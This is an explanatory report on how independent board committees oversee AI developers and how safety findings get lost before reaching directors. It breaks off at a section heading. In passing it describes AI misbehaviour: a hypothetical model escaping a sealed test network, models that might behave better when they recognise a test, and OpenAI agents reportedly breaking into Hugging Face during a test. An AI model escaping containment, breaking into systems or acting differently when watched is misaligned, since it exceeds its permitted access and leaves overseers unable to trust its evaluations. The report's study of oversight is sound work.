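# Independent board committees for AI risk, and the record of boards misled by their own reports

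## What a board committee does and how information reaches it

A board committee is a small group of company directors to whom the full board gives a particular task, such as checking the accounts or setting the chief executive's pay. Several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a committee of directors from outside the company who review what its managers propose to do with a dangerous model and stop them if necessary. The arrangement comes from financial oversight, where it has a long history, a body of rules and many failures. Much of that history concerns how committees get their information. Members work part-time, do not run the tests or keep the books, and learn most of what they know about the company from the people they oversee.

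### Boards, directors and committees

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which sets the company's aims, supervises the managers and can replace the senior ones. The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) describes the British practice of having two kinds of director on one board. Executive directors are managers who also hold a board seat, while non-executive directors come from outside and have no part in running the business. The law holds both equally responsible for the board's decisions, although the non-executive directors come in only for meetings.

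An independent director is a board member who is not an employee and has no tie to the company or its managers that would compromise judgment. NYSE (2003), the listing rules that the New York Stock Exchange adopted that year, left much of the decision about who qualifies to the board itself. The board had to determine that a director had no "material relationship" with the company, and to disclose that determination. Among its fixed tests, the exchange did not allow a company's employee to count as independent until three years after leaving. Owning a lot of the company's shares did not by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange was concerned with independence from management. The fixed tests cover jobs, money and family, but not whether a director understands the business or would challenge the chief executive.

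A committee gets its powers from a charter, a written document that sets out who sits on it, what it must do and what it may demand. The Cadbury Committee published a model charter for audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts. The model called for at least three members, all non-executives, and at least two meetings a year. The committee could investigate any activity within its remit, question any employee and take outside legal or professional advice, and employees were directed to co-operate. It had to meet the external auditors at least once a year with no executive director present.

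To use these strong formal powers, directors need some idea of what to ask, which puts part-time directors at a disadvantage. The Cadbury Committee noted that non-executives have the same right to information as executives but lack their inside knowledge, so their effectiveness depends heavily on the quality of the information they receive. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, described the same gap as a principal-agent problem in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives do the work, have the facts, and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

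A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as helping to build biological weapons or break into computer networks, and what it must do when a model shows them. When Schuett revised the article in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed in their frameworks to pause development or release if safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. A safety report is any document from which directors learn how dangerous a model is and how well the company has safeguarded it, including risk reports and the system cards that developers publish alongside a model.

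### How the audit committee became the standard model

In 1940 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, recommended audit committees after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, where top managers had invented about $20 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets. In 1978 the New York Stock Exchange required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors. By 1989, 97% of major American corporations had an audit committee, according to a study that the Cadbury Committee cited.

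Britain adopted audit committees later, also after scandals. Cambridge Judge Business School recounts that the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up the Cadbury Committee in May 1991, after two companies, Coloroll and Polly Peck, collapsed though their published accounts had shown no sign of trouble. While the committee was at work, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International also failed, and it emerged that Robert Maxwell had taken £440 million from his companies' pension funds. The committee recommended that every listed company have an audit committee of at least three non-executives, most of them independent. It did not ask for a law, and the London exchange instead required companies to follow the committee's code or explain why they had not. British governance still uses this approach.

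In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107–204*, 2002) requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be an independent director who takes no consulting or advisory fees from the company. It puts the committee, rather than managers, in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The committee may also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them whatever the committee thinks appropriate.

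Other parts of the Act govern what the committee is told. The auditor must report to it every alternative accounting treatment discussed with management, the consequences of each, and which one the auditor prefers. The directors should therefore hear about a disagreement between the auditor and the finance department from the auditor as well. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify that they have disclosed to the committee any significant weakness in the company's financial controls, and any fraud by managers, however small. Employees must have a confidential and anonymous way to raise concerns about the accounts.

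The stock exchanges enforce the core of this by refusing to list companies that do not comply, and they also added requirements of their own. The New York exchange required a majority of independent directors on the board and regular meetings of the outside directors without management. It also required wholly independent committees for audit, nominations and pay, each with a written charter, according to FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence*. A company with a single controlling shareholder could skip several of these requirements, but not the audit committee.

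The current SEC rule, *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the Code of Federal Regulations, still gave committees the same powers in June 2026. It binds only companies with listed securities, and a newly listed company can take up to a year to make its whole committee independent. The more important limit is that the powers concern accounting. The rule guarantees the committee an auditor who reports to it directly and a way for employees to report doubts about the books, but it provides no equivalent for an engineer with doubts about an AI model. A developer that wants its safety committee to have such channels has to provide for them some other way, usually in its own charter.

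### The path of one safety finding

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer is six weeks from releasing a model. A tester sets the model to work inside a sealed copy of a corporate network, and in 4 of 50 attempts it finds a way out. The company has a safety framework, an internal safety group and a board committee that can delay the release. The committee can use that power only if the finding gets from the tester to the directors, and it can be lost or distorted at every step. Schuett identified several of these weak points, and the others are common in offices generally.

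Problems can start before there is any finding to report. Somebody had to decide to run this test, and Schuett pointed out that developers may not test for a given capability. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to behaviour in the real world. Future models might recognise a test and behave better during it, which would leave nothing to report. If the four escapes do appear, the tester has to believe they are real. A fault in the test software is the more comfortable explanation, and the escapes may not recur when the test is rerun with slightly different settings.

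The tester's manager then writes up two months of results for the release review. The manager may describe four escapes in 50 runs as "a low rate of containment failures" and put the details in an appendix, or may ask for another 200 runs before passing anything on. That request is scientifically reasonable, but it may also delay the answer past the release date. Schuett noted that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who build it, and that they have strong incentives to ship it quickly. They may play down a worrying result without quite realizing it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a cruder form of pressure, in a hypothetical case where an engineer finds a severe flaw and a research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

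The internal safety group then compares the write-up with the framework and decides whether the model has reached a dangerous level and whether the safeguards are good enough. (OpenAI announced such a body, its Safety Advisory Group, in 2023.) This step probably loses the most information, because whoever reads the verdict may never look at the evidence. For example, escape rates of 8% and 0% can both be reported as "below threshold". An adverse verdict could also lead to a pause, which would cost the company a great deal of money. Schuett warned that the people involved therefore have strong reasons to find the safeguards adequate, or to treat compliance with the framework as a box-ticking exercise.

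The chief executive receives the verdict and decides what to do with it. If the framework requires board review only above the threshold, a verdict below it may never reach the committee. If the verdict does go to the committee, the chief executive's office has a lot of influence over when it goes and how much of the agenda it gets.

The briefing papers come last. The four escapes might get one sentence in a long pack that reaches the directors two days before the meeting, followed by a presentation from an executive who favours release. The Cadbury Committee made the board's chairman responsible for ensuring that non-executives get timely, relevant information suited to their needs, and advised boards to review regularly what they receive. But a director who has never seen the test logs cannot easily tell that something is missing from the summary.

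A warning can often fail to reach the committee intact even when nobody lies and everyone who handles it is fairly conscientious. Suppose that five people or groups handle the finding (tester, manager, safety group, chief executive, and whoever writes the papers), and each passes it on intact nine times out of ten. If their lapses are independent, the committee gets the full warning about 59% of the time, since 0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59. At eight times out of ten, it gets the full warning about 33% of the time. These numbers are made up, and real lapses are surely not independent, because when a company is in a hurry, every level of it is affected.

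The committee can bypass the reporting chain by calling in the tester, hiring its own expert or opening a line for employees' complaints. Schuett proposed internal audit, in which staff test a company's controls and report to the board rather than to the managers they examine.

### Four ways oversight fails

Suppose that the company releases the model and the model does serious damage. The same outcome could have come about in four different ways.

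The committee may have been captured, meaning that it has the facts, or could get them, but defers to management because of ties, dependence or habit. In the example, the directors read the figure of 4 in 50, don't ask to see the logs, and approve the release because the chief executive recommends it and they have always followed his recommendations.

Or the committee may have been misled, meaning that it relied on reports that were false, selective or built on the wrong measure. The briefing paper might correctly state that the model never escaped under standard conditions, but leave out that all four escapes happened under other conditions. Or it might give the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, a number that could be accurate and impressive but doesn't measure whether the model can break out of a network.

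A board may never receive a report about a problem, which is different from being misled by one. This happens when a manager doesn't pass the finding on, or when the finding is judged "below threshold", so no paper goes to the board.

Finally, a board can be told about a problem and fail to act. The directors get the full result, understand that it is serious, ask for a follow-up and put the item on the next quarter's agenda, but by then the model is public. To an outsider this looks a lot like capture by management, and minutes and emails may not settle which it was. Inactive directors may be free of management's influence but overloaded, slow or unsure what they are allowed to do. Delaware law gives directors a duty of oversight, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system and to act on its warnings.

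Sorting failures this way matters because the remedies differ. Tighter rules on directors' ties to the company are a remedy for capture, but they do very little for an independent committee that receives a bad briefing paper. The Sarbanes-Oxley provisions on auditors' reports and anonymous complaints are meant to help boards that are misled or never told about a problem, but they cover only the company's accounts.

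### What inquiries leave out

The most detailed evidence comes from official inquiries, which can compel documents and testimony and often reconstruct who knew what, week by week. Governments and companies hold these inquiries after something has gone badly wrong. When a committee stops a dangerous product, there is no disaster to investigate, and usually no one outside the company hears about it.

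So inquiry reports cannot show how often committees succeed. Suppose 100 dangerous proposals reach board committees in one industry and the committees stop 90 of them. The other ten lead to ten disasters and ten inquiries. In a second industry, only 20 such proposals reach committees, which stop 10, and again there are ten disasters and ten inquiries. The committees succeed 90% of the time in the first industry and 50% in the second, yet a reader of the inquiries sees ten failures out of ten in both. Lawsuits against directors have the same selection problem, since shareholders rarely sue over a loss that did not happen. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because after a disaster the one sentence about four escapes stands out, and it becomes hard to remember how many other sentences in the pack looked just as alarming and came to nothing.

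A good inquiry can establish how a particular warning got lost, and whether the directors were captured, misled, never told or inactive. If the same failure occurred at companies that have little else in common, that is a reason to look for it at an AI developer too, but it does not show how common the failure is among companies that avoided disaster.

The Cadbury Committee cited research in which most British companies with audit committees were enthusiastic about them, but those companies were judging their own arrangements. The Cadbury Committee also believed that a code like its own would have brought several then-recent collapses and frauds to attention earlier. That may well be right, but there is no way to test it.

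## How AI developers' oversight committees are set up

Stock exchanges require board committees for audit, pay and nominations but not for the safety of AI models, so an AI developer that wants outside directors to check its models has to write most of the rules itself. OpenAI has the most detailed rules. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, and OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that the committee will keep those powers. Anthropic relies partly on an outside trust that elects directors. The safety frameworks of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI leave such decisions mostly to managers.

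### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (chief executive of OpenAI) (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of safety systems. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

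This committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board, which would decide what to adopt. Its members included the chief executive and the people who ran the work under review, so it was not independent.

In August, OpenAI (2024) added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, to the board and the committee. A month later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an "independent Board oversight committee". Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman and Taylor left, and the membership list no longer included any employees. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, interpreted Altman's removal as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest.

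The committee also gained the power to approve OpenAI's new safety framework and to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the announcement gave it oversight of launches "along with the full board", on which Altman still sat, so it was unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself. The company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests. Members would have regular contact with safety and security staff, but their main account of a model's dangers would still come from managers who wanted to release it.

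### The agreements with California and Delaware

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed handing its business to a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have turned to charitable work in fields such as health and education, with no stated role in AI safety. That gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a reason to step in. California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state, while Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the PBC, which it named OpenAI Group.

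The California Attorney General and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). The state agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, relying on a list of commitments from the company. A San Francisco court hears any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware obtained very similar commitments the next day.

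Six of the California terms largely determine what the SSC can do. Term 8 limits what directors may consider. The directors of a PBC normally balance profit against purpose, but on safety and security issues OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interests. This rule covers everything the SSC decides. In the earlier example of a model that escaped from a test network in 4 of 50 attempts, a director could not consider the financial cost of a delay.

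Term 8 constrains directors less than it seems to, though. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across the board, benefits all of humanity. A director who sincerely believes that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals could approve a hurried release for the sake of the mission. The rule also applies only to safety and security. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

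Term 9 keeps the SSC within the Foundation and requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. An approval right should mean that the PBC needs approval before it acts, but the term adds "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". It also defines the committee's authority by a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the independent committee.

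OpenAI's safety framework describes something weaker than an "approval right". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework as saying that the SSC can review decisions and require reports from OpenAI's leaders, and that where necessary the board "may reverse a decision". The board can therefore act only after management has made a decision, and only if it hears about it. The SSC has a much stronger check than the framework suggests if the contract requires OpenAI to get its consent before every major release, but if the contract merely restates the framework, the term "approval right" overstates the committee's power.

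Neither the contract nor the 2024 consent is public. OpenAI must give the contract and any material amendment to the California Attorney General, so at least one outsider can check them. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the consent and any other document that defines the committee's job.

Term 10 concerns the committee's chair, who must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's. The agreement names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives the information the company regularly sends the PBC's directors and anything further it sends them about safety. This gives him wide access to board papers, but managers decide what goes into them. If a safety group rates a finding "below threshold" and nobody mentions it to the PBC's board, term 10 does not entitle the chair to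 see it. The committee could still demand the finding under its power to require reports, but only if a member thought to ask.

Under term 11, the SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow release. A member who finds 4 escapes in 50 alarming can therefore vote to stop a release even if managers point out that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI must also tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

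The committee's power over models that OpenAI has not released is less clear. It oversees development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release. The members might argue that stopping a training run or a test is also a "mitigation measure", and management might disagree. The question became practical in the summer of 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in a test, so a power over releases alone would not have covered them.

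Under Term 13, the PBC must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. This right is strong on paper, but it belongs to the Foundation, and the term does not mention the SSC. Unlike a listed company's audit committee, the SSC has no right under the California agreement to hire advisers at the company's expense. It may have to ask the Foundation's board for them, and most of that board's directors also sit on the PBC's board.

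*Not For Private Gain* argued that it was unrealistic to expect part-time directors to exercise the power alone over a company with thousands of employees, and that the SSC should have full-time staff and consulting experts. Nathan Calvin, who signed the statement, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

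Term 14 requires that, within a year of the restructuring, the SSC's chair and "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" serve only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware version just requires two directors who do not sit on the PBC's board. The word "current" may make a difference, because it could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. The main gain may be that OpenAI can no longer change those powers quietly. Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, and urged them to require the committee to record its reasoning in writing whenever it made an important decision. It is unclear how hard the attorneys general will press OpenAI, though California sued the company in late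 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta accused it of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro.

### Who sits on the committee and who can replace them

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing advanced models for the American government. He remains a senior adviser to the government, but in that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

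In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

Christiano, like Kolter, is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The Foundation therefore has two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, which meets the Delaware condition some weeks before the deadline. Whether it meets California's condition depends on the meaning of "current", because Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. The Foundation linked his appointment to its 2025 commitments but did not claim that it fulfilled this one.

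With him, the SSC has five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. (Inside Philanthropy's profile of the board also lists D'Angelo as an SSC member.) Three of them are also directors of the PBC, and the other two serve only the Foundation.

The overlap is larger on the full board. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, all of whom sit on the PBC's board except Kolter. The OpenAI Foundation then appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, to both boards. Counting Christiano, the Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the PBC's board. The Foundation is supposed to control that board, since it appoints the directors and can replace them at any time, but in practice this mostly means that the nine oversee themselves.

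OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who also sit on the PBC's board do hear about the business directly, while Kolter and Christiano depend on observer rights. But the overlap also makes capture more likely. The dual directors owe duties to both bodies, and Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious people could keep the two roles apart. California requires the dual directors to take annual training on this. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that much would depend on its members and their ties to OpenAI. In the same article, Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, said that the committee needed more independence.

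The agreement does not protect the committee's members from removal. Kolter had to be chair when the restructuring took effect, but the terms do not require him to stay, and his successor only has to be a Foundation director who is not on the PBC's board. Unless an unpublished document provides otherwise, the Foundation's board, nearly all of whose members are also PBC directors, can presumably change the committee's membership by an ordinary vote. A change in the committee's authority requires notice to the Attorney General, but a change in membership does not, at least under term 11.

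Other shareholders have less power than the Foundation over the PBC's board. A two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and only the Foundation can appoint replacements. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote, employees and other investors could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft or the Foundation, and removing a director over the Foundation's objection would take about 90% of the remaining votes.

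A stock market listing, which Not For Private Gain and Bartlett both expected OpenAI to seek eventually, would change these numbers. A listed company usually issues new shares, and if that cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, its opponents would need only 78% of the remaining votes. That is still a large share, and shareholders in a listed company are harder to organise than a few large investors. Share-price pressure on directors may matter more. The Foundation also has a financial interest in the share price, because it holds a warrant for additional shares that pays off if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC toward speed.

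A stock exchange listing would do little for the SSC directly, because the rules on audit committees would bind the PBC, and the SSC belongs to the Foundation. OpenAI might also qualify for the exemptions that exchanges give to companies with a controlling shareholder, since the Foundation alone appoints the directors. In that case, the California agreement would cover some of what the exemptions remove. It requires a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board and wholly independent committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, though the board itself decides who counts as independent.

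### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a PBC but has no nonprofit parent. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can elect and remove a share of its directors that grows over time to a majority, and other stockholders elect the rest. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A public listing would probably make such a supermajority harder to assemble by spreading the shares among many more holders, though much would depend on how many votes the founders and early investors kept.

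The trustees can therefore influence who oversees management, which is different from overseeing a release. Stelling and colleagues examined the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. They made the decision and shared it with the board and the trust. The trust received the safeguards report, along with feedback from inside and outside the company, before Anthropic deployed the model. Anthropic also had to consult the trust about changes to the policy.

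The directors and trustees received a good deal of information, but the policy gave neither body a specific power to stop a model. A board can always overrule or dismiss a chief executive, and the trust can replace directors, but these are slow and drastic ways to object to a single release. The policy also did not give the directors their own technical staff. It did let employees report breaches anonymously, and it directed complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to one or more directors.

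Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 with a policy that relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps (Anthropic, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, April 2026). Stelling and colleagues note that the new policy removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally and that Anthropic published extensive reasons. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

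This is a big change for directors. If the company has made a fixed promise to pause, a director who wants a pause has to show only that the safeguards fall short. Under the new policy, the director may also have to win an argument about how far Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, and most of the evidence for that also comes from management.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Under ordinary company law, shareholders at these companies have the power to choose directors, and at three of the companies one or two people hold most of that power. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares with extra voting rights. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta in the same way, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. A further share listing would not reduce a founder's control if the founder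 kept shares with extra votes, nor would it require the company to set up an AI safety committee.

The safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI contain little about directors. Google DeepMind's used to name three internal councils that might review its decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who decides. Meta's framework mentions a leadership team. Microsoft's gives responsibility to designated senior executives and subjects the framework to internal audit, but it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only whether staff followed procedure. xAI's framework is vague about who decides whether a model may go ahead and includes no structured reporting to senior managers or the board.

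The table compares the six companies. OpenAI's entries are based on the 2025 agreements and the framework. The other companies' entries are based on their ownership and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, including Anthropic's policy of May 2025.

| Developer | Who appoints and removes directors | What directors must see | Who can stop a model | Directors' own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
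| OpenAI | Foundation appoints and removes; two-thirds of shareholders can also remove some | Safety briefings, and reports on request | SSC, as well as management | None by name; the Foundation can call on company staff |
| Anthropic | Trust and stockholders | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None specified |
| Google | Shareholders, with two founders holding most votes | Little or nothing specified | An unnamed "governance function" | None specified |
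| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes | Little or nothing specified | A leadership team | None specified |
| Microsoft | Shareholders | Little or nothing specified | Designated executives | None specified; internal audit has a role |
| xAI | Musk, through his control of the company | Nothing specified | Unclear | None specified |

Any of these boards could order management to hold back a model, since directors have authority over the whole business. But unless a written rule requires managers to report safety findings to the board, the directors may never learn that they have a decision to make.

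### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores run from 0%, for a framework that does not mention the subject, to 100%, with 25% for a partial treatment with few details. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others reviewed every score for consistency. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations.

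The study found some form of board-level risk oversight at only three of the twelve developers. On its criterion for board risk committees, OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Including Anthropic in the three is slightly generous, because the study notes that it had no designated risk committee. It got its 25% because its board approved the policy and received reports. On a separate criterion, for an oversight body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% for its trust, and ten of the twelve developers scored zero.

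Naver scored 90% for a framework that leaves final decisions to "the board (or the risk management committee)". The score reflects a clear written commitment, but it does not measure whether the directors would understand a test result or ever refuse a request. OpenAI got the same score for text that predates the attorney general agreements. Its framework got 0% for internal audit, as did those of six other developers.

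The scores cover only the frameworks. A company that described a good board committee in its bylaws or annual filings would get no credit for it, so the nine low scores do not prove that nine boards ignore AI risk. A high score also does not prove that a company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing test results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall.

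The median score for governance as a whole was 20%, while a developer that copied the best existing text on each point would score 75%, the widest gap of the four areas in the study. The study suggests that better governance may mainly require adopting what banks and nuclear operators already do, whereas nobody yet has good methods for measuring some of the risks. That seems plausible for setting up a committee, but less obviously true of the committee's work, because a bank's risk committee can draw on far better measurements than an AI developer's can.

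### What laws and the White House accord ask of boards

The European Union's AI Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market. A developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges it to send a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety and security chapter also calls for signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks. They can give this responsibility to a specific committee of their management body, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. OpenAI's SSC seems to fit this description.

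The EU AI Act is binding, but signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance in another way, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code does not require that a developer's oversight committee be able to halt a release.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows it, but the law does not require a board committee. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give developers an incentive to promise less in their frameworks, so that they have fewer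 commitments to break.

SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. American law has long required a similar channel for complaints about accounting. In the example of the escaping model, the tester could use the SB 53 channel to get the finding to the board without going through the manager who wrote the summary. But if the company shares reports only once a quarter, the model could be public before the directors read the tester's report.

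Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). A board committee on AI risk would go well beyond the published frameworks of Google, Meta and xAI. ITPro reports that OpenAI has cited the accord as a reason for giving four outside organisations access to its models and staff. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026). The only obligations a court can enforce that require a board committee with the power to stop a release are in OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, which bind no other developer.

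## Economic models of why directors are told less than managers know

Safety committees depend on what managers tell them. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what a well-informed person will tell a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. Their models are mathematical games in which both sides are rational and know what the other wants. Most of the models are about salesmen, investors or ordinary company boards, so they apply only loosely to safety committees.

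Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into two families of models. In the first, people can claim anything and nobody can check it. In the second, they can withhold information but cannot lie. A safety report contains both kinds of statement, since "we are confident in our safeguards" fits the first family and a test log fits the second. Kartik's own model covers the cases in between, where lying is possible but costly.

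### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a number and a receiver who has to act on it. They proved that the sender in effect reveals only which interval the number lies in, and that the report is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it, but the theorem stands.)

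Suppose a model's risk, *r*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager knows *r*, but the board does not. The board chooses a level of caution, *a*, and loses (*a* − *r*)². The manager loses (*a* − (*r* − 0.1))², so the manager wants the board to act as if the risk were 0.1 lower than it is.

If the board believed any number it heard, a manager who wanted it to be slightly more lax and knew the risk was 0.6 would report 0.5. The board would expect this and add 0.1, so the manager would report 0.4, and so on until precise numbers meant nothing. A coarse message can still be credible, because lying in coarse terms means telling a big lie, which would make the board more lax than even the manager wants.

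Say there are two messages, "low" for risks below some boundary *t* and "high" for risks above it. After "low" the board's best choice is the midpoint, *t*/2, and after "high" it is (1 + *t*)/2. A manager whose risk is exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two, so that manager's ideal, *t* − 0.1, has to lie halfway between them:

*t* − 0.1 = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = 0.7.

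The board therefore sets its caution at 0.35 after "low" and at 0.85 after "high". A manager with a risk of 0.8 would like a caution level of 0.7, and reports "high" because 0.85 is closer to 0.7 than 0.35 is. Three messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. The boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.5 + 2*b* for a bias of *b*. At *b* = 0.25 the boundary reaches 1, so every manager reports "low" and the board learns nothing from the report.

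The "low" message covers 70% of the range and "high" only 30%, so the board learns more from a reluctant manager's warning than from a reassurance. The model also suggests that a committee would gain little by asking for a ten-point risk scale, and more by getting its reports from people who benefit less from a release, such as staff whose bonuses do not depend on the launch date. At a bias of 0.05, the manager can credibly send three different messages instead of two.

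With two messages the board's average loss is about 0.031, against 0.083 with no information. But if the board let the manager decide, it would lose only 0.01, the square of the manager's bias of 0.1. In this example the board does best by deferring to management, and that remains true up to a bias of about 0.29. This is a good reason not to take the quadratic losses too seriously for AI. They treat excess caution and excess risk as equally bad, so needlessly delaying a chatbot counts as much as releasing something dangerous if the two errors are the same size. The board in the model also knows exactly how biased the manager is, while real directors have to guess.

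### Evidence that the board can check

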